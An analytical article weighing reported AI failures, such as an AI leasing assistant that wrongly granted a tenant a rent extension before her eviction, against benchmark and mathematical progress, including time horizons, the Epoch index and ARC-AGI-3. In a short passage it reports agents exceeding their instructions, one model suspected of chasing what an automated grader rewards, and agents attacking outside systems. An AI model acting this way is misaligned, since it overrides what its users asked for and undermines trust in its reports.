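# AI failures in the news and the pace of AI progress: how to weigh one against the other

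## What gets reported as an AI failure, and how progress is measured

News coverage of artificial intelligence (AI) mixes reports of failure with reports of progress. A headline failure is an error or harmful act by an AI system that the press or social media treat as notable. A report of progress describes a system that did something no earlier system could do or beat the previous best score on a test. People use both to judge how able AI systems are and how fast they are improving, and the two often suggest opposite conclusions within the same week.

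The third week of November 2026 is a fair example. On Thursday 19 November a landlord in Raleigh, North Carolina, locked Laura Mack out of her apartment over $3,934.17 in unpaid rent. Eleven days earlier she had asked by email whether she could pay on 30 November, and had received a reply, signed with the name of the apartment complex, that the date "works". Sukheja's *Woman evicted from North Carolina home* reports that the leasing office later told her its AI assistant, Olivia, had written the emails and granted the extension by mistake. The local broadcaster WRAL reported the case, and outlets around the world repeated it.

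On the Friday, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked it out with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and he published it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the result in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the 17 million lines of code. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, and several separate proof checkers accepted the proof.

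The mathematics has been checked about as well as a result can be, but the evidence for Claude's share in it is testimony. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) relays Alpöge's own account, in which he steered an internal version of Claude towards a promising approach and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. In Raleigh, the wording of the emails is clear, but almost everything about what caused the eviction is disputed.

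### Five kinds of headline failure

A reported AI failure can have at least four sources. The model is the trained network that produces the text or action. The product is what a company builds around the model, such as its instructions, voice and access to records. The user asks the question and acts on the answer. The deploying company decides where to put the product and what it may promise. News stories rarely distinguish between these sources, but what a failure is evidence of depends largely on which one caused it.

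**Wrong answers to easy questions** spread fastest because anyone can see the mistake. On 12 April 2026, an X user called Husk posted a video of a voice chat in which ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, spelled "December" with the letter X. The Poke's *This video of ChatGPT insisting that ‘December’ is spelt with X* (2026) collected the replies, including one from a user who reported the same experience. Nobody has established whether the model or another part of the product caused the error. A voice product may run on a smaller, faster model than the company's best, so the clip is weak evidence about *frontier models*, the most capable ones available at a given date.

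A short video also doesn't show what the user said before it began, which can affect the answer. Financial Express describes a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports* in which Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues gave chatbots 100 false statements, such as that a square has five sides, and repeated some of them up to 50 times in one conversation. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model several generations old, at first rejected 96 of the 100 statements but accepted 18 of those 96 after 50 repetitions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model that is also old by now, affirmed false statements only about 0.08% of the time. These results don't explain the "December" video, but they show that a model can give a wrong answer at the end of a conversation that it wouldn't give if asked the same question in a new one.

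**Invented facts and citations**, which researchers call hallucinations, are harder for a reader to spot. *Как разбиваются сердца тех, кто влюбился в ИИ-бота*, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's round-up of AI mishaps from November 2026, includes a case from Education Scotland, a government education agency. A lecturer at the University of Edinburgh found about 20 references to non-existent articles, books and studies in the agency's papers on curriculum reform. The agency corrected some of the errors and added a note to the documents that it had used AI, so it is fairly clear that the model made up the references and the agency published them without checking them. Court filings that cite imaginary cases follow the same pattern.

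**Bad advice or promises from deployed products** reach people who have little reason to doubt them. Most later stories cite Air Canada's chatbot as the precedent. Jake Moffatt consulted it after his grandmother died, and it told him that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline did not allow retroactive claims and refused to pay. In February 2024 the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in his favour and awarded him 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that the airline had argued the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission". Of all the cases in this section, this one most firmly establishes who is responsible for the error, because a tribunal heard both sides. But the ruling concerns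 liability, so it does not show how often chatbots are wrong or what the best of them could do.

The landlord's account makes the Raleigh case different from Air Canada's. Its spokesman told WRAL that a court had already ruled for the complex on 23 October, more than two weeks before the emails. He said the emails concerned a debt that Mack owed regardless and did not affect the court's order, and that staff told her on 18 November that a payment arrangement would not stop the lockout. Mack says the complex had overridden earlier judgments against her once she paid. If the landlord is right about the order, a correct email from Olivia would not have cancelled the eviction, but it could have warned Mack eight days before she received the eviction notice on 16 November.

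It is unclear whether the company accepts the AI explanation. Landymore (2026), in *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman*, reports the landlord's claim that Olivia acted without its knowledge, but Jennings, in *Raleigh Tenant Gets An Email Saying She Has Until The 30th*, writes that the property manager neither confirmed nor denied that an AI system sent the emails. It does seem clear that the deployment was faulty. Landymore reports that Olivia's messages normally carry a label identifying them as AI, but the ones Mack received had none. The messages also mentioned the hole in her bathroom ceiling, which helped persuade her that a person was writing.

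The users played a larger part in a case on Mount Shasta in California, where three novice hikers needed rescue at the end of August 2026 after planning their climb with Gemini, Google's chatbot. CBS News' *Hikers rescued from California's Mount Shasta* closely follows the original source, a press release from the Siskiyou County Sheriff's Office. The men left base camp at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and reached the summit at 7 p.m., seven hours after the recommended time to turn back. They came down in the dark, lost the route, and spent the night in a canyon after one of them injured a knee. The sheriff's office blamed Gemini for advising far too little food and water. That charge rests on what the hikers told a deputy. The plan was also for an eight-hour ascent, and the climb took sixteen, so a packing list that suited the plan would have run short even if a person had written it.

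Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, gave a milder verdict in Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026). He said the information "wasn't terrible" and that the men had poor mountain sense and made bad decisions. The article also describes two incidents that didn't lead to a rescue but are better evidence against the software. One visitor carried a printed AI-made map that Meyers thought was really bad, and a woman camped in a prohibited area because ChatGPT had told her she could. The dramatic incident made the news, but of the three, it is the hardest one in which to isolate the AI's share of the blame.

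**Agents that act beyond their instructions** are a newer kind of failure. An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps instead of only answering. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, one of its frontier models, on 17 November 2026. Within days, the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that "mission creep" was common, with the model solving very hard problems but misjudging what the user wanted done. He suspects that Astra pursues whatever an automated grader would score highly. If so, the fault is in the model and comes from its training. This is an informed guess from one reviewer and the users he heard from, and no controlled test supports it. The most extreme cases of this kind are agents that attacked outside computer systems.

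**Launches and business projects that disappoint** are often the least informative about what a model can do. Most of the user feedback that Zvi gathered on Astra was negative, for example, but he still rates its intelligence as very high. Vedomosti reports a case from China in which the software produced what the company wanted and the mistake was the company's. The company, which was behind a wholly AI-generated television serial, sold advertising on its heroine's social media account, and in one clip she praised the comfort of her contact lenses. Viewers were furious that a character without real eyes was endorsing them. On 17 November a regulator in Guangzhou fined the rights holder about $10,000, formally because lenses are medical devices and the company lacked the permit to advertise them.

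Some reported "AI failures" also involve no AI. On 4 November, staff at an H-E-B supermarket in Austin, Texas, accused a regular customer of theft and told him that the security system had matched his car. The next day, by the customer's account, another manager admitted the error and blamed AI that sometimes misidentifies faces and cars. After the customer's Reddit post spread widely, the chain apologised, said that it did not use AI, and blamed human error. H-E-B had an interest in the outcome, so its statement isn't conclusive. Still, blaming AI is a convenient excuse for an embarrassed employee, and a first report that relies on that explanation deserves some suspicion.

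### How progress is measured

The basic tool for measuring AI progress is the *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks on which testers score and compare models. In AA-AnalystAgent, for instance, a model uses real spreadsheets and reports to work out things like California Medicaid's spending on medical transport. The scoring rule matters as much as the tasks. Some benchmarks give partial credit for unfinished work, but on the main measure of Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, a submission scores zero if it contains one material factual error, such as an invented citation.

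Scoring rules also distinguish capability from reliability, which headlines conflate. *Capability* is what a system can do at its best, or at a stated success rate, on a given kind of task. *Reliability* is how consistently it does the task across repeated runs, small changes of wording and ordinary conditions. International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figure for Astra on AA-AnalystAgent, where the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five of five independent attempts. That score, like a news report of one wrong answer, could reflect limited capability or imperfect reliability. If Astra always gets some questions right and always fails the rest, its score on a single attempt is also 62.5%, and it is perfectly consistent but lacks an ability that more than a third of the questions require. If every question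 is equally hard for it, its single-attempt score is the fifth root of 0.625, or about 91%, and it can answer every question but gets about one in eleven wrong on each attempt.

A combined index merges many benchmarks into one number. The testing firm Artificial Analysis bases its Intelligence Index on nine tests, which its *Intelligence Benchmarking* groups under knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Merging tests makes the result less sensitive to the quirks of any one of them, but it also hides where a model is strong or weak. The firm changes the set of tests over time, so a score means little without the index version.

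This unevenness is called *jaggedness*. A system can be expert at some hard tasks and poor at others that people find easy. In a benchmark from late November, nine models each controlled a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that Astra came first and earned full marks at a toy piano, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine. In a separate experiment with physical robot arms, she writes, researchers improved the control software around Astra without changing the model, and its successes at standing three bottles upright rose from five in ten to ten in ten. Part of what looked like a missing ability had been a fault in the software. People still make large claims for jagged systems as a whole. Zvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's rival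 to Astra, "jagged AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches people across most mental work.

*Time horizons* express ability in a unit that outsiders can picture. The evaluation organisation METR takes software tasks, records how long skilled people need for each, and lets a model attempt them. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

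p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·ln t))

Here a reflects the model's general strength and b how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is one half, which is where ln t = a/b. The 80% horizon is where a − b·ln t = ln 4, and it is always shorter. It is a quarter of the 50% horizon when b is 1 and a sixteenth when b is one half. A model with a 50% horizon of several hours fails half of the tasks of that length by definition, and under the curve it also fails some short ones, so the horizon does not mean that the model can be trusted with any job of that length.

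The time a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely rises between about two and thirty minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR itself sees problems at the top of the scale. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also say that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

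Evidence from real use avoids some of these problems. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models actual work tasks from Epoch AI, the research institute that published the test. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index, met Epoch's standard for an employee. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, suggests why models can do well on benchmarks and still fall short at work. A benchmark needs tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed, which favors clear-cut problems over messier, ordinary work. He prefers data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their jobs. Those data are also selective, because the companies choose what to release and staff choose which jobs to give to an AI. Naam notes that Anthropic has published less of this data than OpenAI.

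By these measures, the two stories from November have little to do with each other. A reader can accept the computer-checked proof and still distrust the email assistant that agreed to the wrong date. The stories conflict only when people use them to support broader beliefs about how capable and reliable AI systems are, and how quickly each of those qualities is changing. When the two kinds of news conflict, which of those beliefs should change, and by how much?

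## The view that failures show missing abilities

One view is that AI's failures should make its successes count for less. On this view, a system that wins gold at a mathematical olympiad but misreads a wall clock has shown less ability than a person who wins gold, because any person who could do the mathematics could also read the clock. Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes this case carefully in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has made it more bluntly for years. Both write mainly about large language models (LLMs), the networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn by predicting the next word of a text.

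Mitchell doesn't deny the achievements, and she accepts that these systems can assist or even replace human intelligence in some areas. She objects to what people infer from them. LLMs, she writes, "perform extremely well until, often unexpectedly, they don't", whereas in people "one kind of skill can often predict abilities at similar skills". Neither she nor Marcus sets the argument out in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

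1. People who can do the hard task can almost always do the easy one.
2. These systems often can't do the easy one.
3. So their success on the hard task comes from something other than the general ability it would show in a person.
4. That something may be missing in a new situation, so success on tests won't reliably carry over.

Marcus goes further and says that this kind of model can't acquire what it lacks. He argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) that pure scaling (building ever larger models on ever more data) had failed to produce AGI. He told Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, that companies selling agents were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools". One of those agents had spent fourteen minutes trying to pick a value from a drop-down menu.

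### The clock and the gold medal

The best-known example comes from *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, which contrasts AI results in competition mathematics and clock reading. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold, within the contest's four-and-a-half-hour limit. On ClockBench, a test with 720 questions about 180 clock designs, the best model read the time correctly in 50.1% of cases, against 90.1% for people. (The chapter's chart gives 50.6%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High in March 2026.) When people were wrong, their median error was three minutes, while the models' was between one and three hours.

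The argument pairs results from two different systems. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that "the same top-tier model" won the medal and misread the clocks, but Google's system won the medal and OpenAI's led the clock test. A failure on an easy task casts doubt on a success only if both come from the same system, because two specialized systems with different weaknesses would produce the same headline.

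A better comparison in the same chapter got less attention. It shows the same models doing well on hard questions about images and very badly on an easy one. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions that combine text with diagrams, charts and tables, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.9%, not far below the best human expert's 88.6%. On ClockBench it scored 8.9%. GPT-5.2 scored 86.7% on MMMU and 15% on ClockBench. The two tests may have used different settings, but no plausible difference would explain gaps of more than 70 points.

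*Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), a benchmark of clocks, gauges and meters, found that many models tended to answer "10:10" whatever the clock showed, probably because clocks in advertisements are so often set to that time. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* suggests that the task requires reasoning in images instead of words. If so, the models lack a visual ability that is only loosely connected to mathematics, which the olympiad system did in text.

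AI systems have also improved at reading clocks since March. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to draw clocks at a requested time, then had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and a small network built only for reading clocks read the results. On quarter-hours, GPT-5.6 Sol read 71.8% of the images as showing the requested time, Claude Opus 5 63.1%, and the small network 77.7%. On times that weren't multiples of five minutes, the small network's share was 77.6%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's fell to 50.7% and Claude Opus 5's to 46.7%.

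A badly drawn clock lowers these scores as much as a bad reading does, so they don't measure reading accuracy alone. But the specialist's score barely changed, so the drop probably comes from worse reading. The researchers also capped the length of the models' replies, which may have prevented some answers. On this evidence, two strong models of mid-2026 could often read a clock at a familiar time but were much worse at an awkward one.

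AI models seem to read clocks better when a tester breaks the task up. In *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol and a recent Claude model each reported where the two hands pointed on thousands of dials, without having to name the time. The two models put 96% of the dials in the main study into the same category. That figure measures agreement rather than accuracy, the categories allowed an error of five minutes, and a shared bias towards 10:10 would raise it. Still, models that misread clocks by hours at random could not agree so often.

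This weakens the second step of the argument, because a model that didn't do a task may still be able to do it. Getting a model to show an ability it has, through the prompt, settings or tools, is called *elicitation*, and poor elicitation looks just like a missing ability. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) reports how often models correctly said which way each of 61 symbols on an eye chart pointed. In their fast modes, GPT got 97.0% right, Claude 76.3%, Grok 64.1% and Gemini 43.0%. When accessed directly through its programming interface, Claude got 98.6% with full instructions and 50.1% with shortened ones. Someone who saw only the 50.1% score might have concluded that Claude couldn't read an eye chart.

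### What else could produce the right answer

The third step needs an explanation of how a system could pass a hard test without the ability the test is meant to measure, and Mitchell offers several. The answers may have been in the training data. For example, GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. A system may also use a cue that happens to go with the right answer. A 2018 skin lesion classifier was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them.

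Her main evidence of brittleness is a study by researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to primary-school word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190. A solver that subtracts the five small kiwis gets 185, and has apparently matched the wording to a familiar kind of sum without considering that small kiwis still count. All the models in the study did substantially worse with the added details. This evidence is more relevant than the clocks, because the easy task and the hard one are both mathematics problems stated in words.

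The title of another Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), became a slogan for this view. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues used four puzzles, whose difficulty they could raise in steps, to test models that write out long working before they answer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small versions of the puzzles but none past a certain size. Near that size they wrote less working instead of more, and giving them the solution method hardly helped.

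The best-known reply, Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), began partly as a joke, but two of its objections were serious. The Apple team required every move in full, and a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 moves, more than the models had room to write. Models also scored zero on versions of the river-crossing puzzle that had no solution, those with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the Hanoi moves, models could write it.

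Those objections account for the failures on the largest puzzles, but not for every failure in the paper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, yet failed a solvable river crossing with three pairs that takes only 11. The Apple team guessed that the web contains many worked examples of the tower and few of the larger crossings, which is the kind of explanation that would support Mitchell's argument.

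Later results on similar puzzles indicate the size of the effect. Stanford HAI reports a comparison on eight kinds of planning problem, including the block-stacking that Apple had used. The figures in its charts add up to 205 of 360 tasks solved by GPT-5, which came out two months after the Apple paper, and 204 by LAMA, a conventional planning program. When the researchers scrambled the descriptions to disguise each problem's structure, LAMA still solved 204, because it works from the logical form and ignores the words. GPT-5 solved 152, so about a quarter of its success depended on familiar wording. People would presumably also do worse with scrambled descriptions, but the charts include no human scores for comparison.

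A system can even draw the wrong conclusions from a partial success. In the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, players have to discover the rules. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes games in which Claude Opus 4.7 cleared the first level with a missing or distorted idea of the rules, then confidently based a wrong strategy for the second level on it. A score that counts cleared levels would overstate the model's understanding.

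The third step is therefore sound as a warning about what a score proves, but much weaker as a verdict on any particular success. Mitchell objects to giving LLMs exams written for people because the exams rest on assumptions about people, for example that the candidate hasn't memorised large parts of the internet. The same objection applies to failures. A person who couldn't read a clock would be unlikely to do well at the olympiad, because in people those abilities go together. If they don't go together in LLMs, a misread clock is evidence of trouble with clocks and very weak evidence against a proof, which other people can check line by line. Jaggedness means that a gold medal doesn't establish all-round ability, but the medal is still evidence of mathematical ability.

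Models also sometimes succeed on new problems. MathArena tests them on mathematics contests soon after the contests are held, which leaves little time for the answers to get into training data. Stanford HAI puts the top MathArena score at about 97% in December 2025, although models still performed well below people when they had to write full proofs. Claude also could not have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had one. In mathematics at least, the fourth step is too strong unless "new situations" means new kinds of task and not just new problems.

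### Fixed examples and unfixed classes

The main objection to this view is that later models have often succeeded at tasks that critics chose as examples of failure. When ClockBench launched in September 2025, The Decoder reported a top score of 13.3%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six months later the top score was 50.6%. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since a later version of the leaderboard lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 18.9%, but a single chart shows OpenAI's models improving from 15% with GPT-5.2 to 50.6% with GPT-5.4. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 99.9% on it, although the model scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up.

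People who forecast AI for a living have made the same mistake. A forecaster who writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence made predictions in mid-January 2026 about the year's AI progress. By early March, she judged that her prediction about the length of software tasks AI could complete was already clearly too cautious. Over the summer, she decided she had also been wrong to predict that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, though on a closer look she found that case more ambiguous.

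The reply is that fixing one failure doesn't fix others of the same kind. A developer can train a model on clocks, or on a puzzle it recently got wrong in public, without removing the underlying weakness, which can still cause failures elsewhere. Stanford HAI describes a direct test of this, in which researchers gave models further training on 5,000 synthetic clock images. The models improved on familiar styles of clock but not on real photographs, or on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. Conde, one of the researchers, told IEEE Spectrum (2025) that "we cannot take model performance for granted".

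Cazzaniga's experiment on *drawing* clocks is more recent, and its results are more mixed. He asked 20 current image models for three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. When the prompt gave the times in digits, only 34% of the images had all three clocks right. Flux.2 Max, Flux.2 Pro and MAI Image 2.5 set every clock to 10:10. But two models, GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst, drew every requested time correctly from text alone. Because the test used three arbitrary times in three kinds of scene, the improvement in those two models seems to extend beyond a single notorious example.

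The same study shows how hard it is to say what the others lacked. When Cazzaniga attached a simple drawing of the dials he wanted, the share of fully correct images rose to 75%, and MAI Image 2.5 went from zero correct out of nine to all nine. It could already draw hands at those angles but couldn't work out the angles from the words.

Some weaknesses have survived many generations of model. Mitchell complains that LLMs lack a sense of when to be confident, and *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that GPT-5.5 led important benchmarks but had trouble telling what it knew from what it didn't. In Fast Company's *AI is still both more and less amazing than we think* (February 2026), Harry McCracken writes that Claude Opus 4.6 raised points he had missed when it critiqued an essay, but the same day kept crediting newspaper comics to the wrong cartoonists. The essay, by the entrepreneur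 Matt Shumer, claimed that whatever AI "kind of" does today it will almost certainly do near perfectly in six months. McCracken thought this extremely unlikely, and the clock scores support him, since the best model went from very bad to only half right in six months.

The reply means little unless its defenders name the class in advance. Suppose they name reading analog clocks. The reply would gain support if new models did well on the published sample clocks and on quarter-hours, but much worse on private test images, odd minutes and unusual dials. It would lose support if scores on the private images approached the 90% that people score, the typical error shrank from hours to minutes, and models also got better at reading gauges and meters without special training.

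The evidence so far is mixed. ClockBench keeps its full set of questions private, as The Decoder notes, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation for the jump to 50.6%, which weakens the reply. The drop on odd minutes that Güzelant and colleagues found supports it. The defenders can't redefine the class as "simple visual tasks" once models read clocks well, because then no result could ever count against them.

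### Marcus's dated predictions

Marcus makes predictions that can be checked. In *Review of past predictions*, he was highly confident that AGI would not arrive in 2025, and that by the end of that year no single system would solve more than four of the Marcus-Brundage tasks, a list of hard challenges he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. In December 2025 he judged that sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions had come true.

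Marcus was grading his own predictions, and some of them are hard to get wrong. For example, he predicted that agents wouldn't be "reliable" but set no threshold for reliability. Stanford HAI's figures for 2025 fit that prediction, since agents failed about one in three attempts on structured tests. But accuracy on one of those tests, in which agents operate ordinary computer software, rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, and a prediction about reliability alone doesn't indicate a change that large. Marcus does sometimes find fault with his own forecasts. He had predicted that people would see 2024 as the year of AI disillusionment, and in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* he called that forecast "overstated".

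He predicted that AGI would again fail to arrive in 2026. By late November that was holding up on any demanding definition, since none of the models that Hong gave real work met Epoch's standard for an employee. Mollick's "jagged AGI" shows how much depends on the definition. He also expected household robots to be "all demo and very little product". Robots managed only 12% of real household tasks in Stanford HAI's most recent figures, which is consistent with his prediction, but those figures describe 2025 and don't measure sales. He predicted that people would look back on 2025 as the peak of a bubble, but added that valuations might rise before they fell, so no market price in 2026 could refute the prediction.

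His remark in the same post that many would agree scaling had reached "diminishing returns" has held up less well. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score in Stanford HAI's chart for 2025 was 31.3%. OpenAI reports a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra, on a later version that the test's makers had corrected. Marcus can fairly answer that he meant *pure* scaling, and that much of the gain may have come from other kinds of training. But anyone who took "diminishing returns" to mean that test scores would level off in 2026 was badly misled.

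## The view that the trend outweighs the failures

Some people who follow AI closely think that isolated errors are weak evidence of whether the technology is improving, or how fast, because a reported failure describes a system at only one date. The voice chat that spelled "December" with an X, for example, is compatible with rapid progress, no progress or decline. Telling these apart requires giving the same tasks to older and newer systems.

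The freelance journalist Garrison Lovely makes this case in *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* (2025). He sees "a widening gap between AI's public face and its true capabilities". Ordinary users still saw chatbots fail to count the Rs in "strawberry", while in about a year the best models went from barely beating chance on PhD-level science questions to outscoring experts. Most people don't do graduate-level science, so they had no reason to notice this progress.

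In June 2024, Lovely wrote that he had seen only marginal improvements since GPT-4, and he predicted that the next generation would disappoint. He changed his mind after *reasoning models* appeared, which spend extra computing time working through a hard question before they answer. OpenAI announced one of them, o3, on 20 December 2024. The next day, Lovely found headlines in the New York Times, WIRED, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg suggesting that AI progress was slowing. He thought the stories together gave a misleading picture, though he didn't think the individual stories were bad.

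The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, calls the tasks AI does well "peaks" and those it does badly "valleys" in its long report, *Beyond the AI Hype*. CFG judges AI's potential by the peaks because people can choose to use a system only where it is strong, as biologists do when they predict the shapes of proteins. Its shorter FAQ, also called *Beyond the AI hype*, notes that some routes to a large impact, such as faster science, may need neither wide adoption nor perfect reliability.

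This is a good argument about potential benefits, but it assumes that users know which tasks AI does badly. Laura Mack didn't choose to negotiate her rent with an AI system and had no way of knowing that it couldn't be trusted with dates. CFG concedes that AI's weaknesses can do harm when companies misapply it at scale.

A more recent version comes from Zvi's newsletter, *AI #179 Part 1*. In the summer of 2026, a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find papers on graph theory and discovered that it had also searched for Netflix, a burger chain and five dictionary entries for the word "they". Zvi took this as a sign of flawed training, but advised readers to "think in orders of magnitude". If an AI searches a hundred times faster and more cheaply than a person and wastes 90% of its searches, it still comes out ten times ahead. This reasoning works because a pointless search does almost no harm. It wouldn't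 work for an agent that deletes files or makes promises to tenants, where one bad action can do more harm than many good ones can make up for.

### The trend on a combined index

The best single measure for this view is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on dozens of benchmarks. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so twenty points is the distance between those two models. These are some of the models that held the record on release, from a table that Epoch AI compiled on 1 September 2026:

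| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release two days after Epoch AI collected this data, scored 167. That is 17 points above GPT-5 in 13 months, nearly as large a gain as the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Epoch fits a straight line to the reasoning models that set records, and it rises 14 points a year. The line gives 165.3 for early September 2026, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8, so Astra was slightly above the trend and well within the range.

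An undated Globaia web page displaying Epoch's data puts the frontier at 174. It puts GPT-4 at 122, four points below the figure in Epoch's table, so the two may not use quite the same scale. If they do, the frontier in late November was near the top of the range implied by Epoch's line, and progress had not slowed.

How much progress sped up depends on how one divides the data. Epoch AI's figures of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models come from separating the models by type, and the newer type happened to be the better one. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI tracked the best score regardless of model type and found that progress became about 90% faster in April 2024, which is a fairer summary of how fast the frontier moved.

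The early rows of the table also support part of what Lovely later took back. The record rose by only 2.6 points in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so "marginal improvements" was an accurate description in June 2024. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, and that no later model has led for even a third as long. Lovely was wrong to expect the slow progress to continue. Anyone who extends today's trend into 2027 could make the same mistake, because the slope has already changed once without much warning and could change again, in either direction.

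The index is also too imprecise to detect a short pause. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress at the usual rate. One new point on this chart is therefore not enough evidence that AI has stalled since the spring or sped up since the summer.

When the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index changes version, a model can go from looking like a disappointment to looking like a solid advance within days. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* relayed a first reading in which Astra's performance was "similar" to that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised several of the tests for an edition dated 4 September, which gave Astra a 4-point lead. Five days later, Artificial Analysis put the lead at 6 points.

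Later scores need the same care. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 in November, twelve points more than Astra had in September. But Artificial Analysis has since given the same Astra a score of 57. If that is the right comparison, the gain is only eight points, a third less than it first appeared.

### From under 1% to 62.7% in six months

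The steepest rise in scores in 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games whose rules players have to discover. At its release in March, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the best model scored 0.37%, although people with no instructions had solved all 135 games. A revision in April raised the best launch score to 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. By July the record was 7.8%, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 then raised it to 30.2%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

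These percentages depend on how efficiently a model plays, not just on how many games it solves. The score for each level is the number of actions a good human player needs divided by the number the model needs, squared and capped at 1. A model that takes 100 actions where the person takes 10 therefore earns 1%. A model that finished every level with twice the human's actions would score 25%, and if it cut them to about 1.26 times the human's, it would score 62.7% without solving any new games. Some of the rise may come from such efficiency gains, but not all of it, because Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before.

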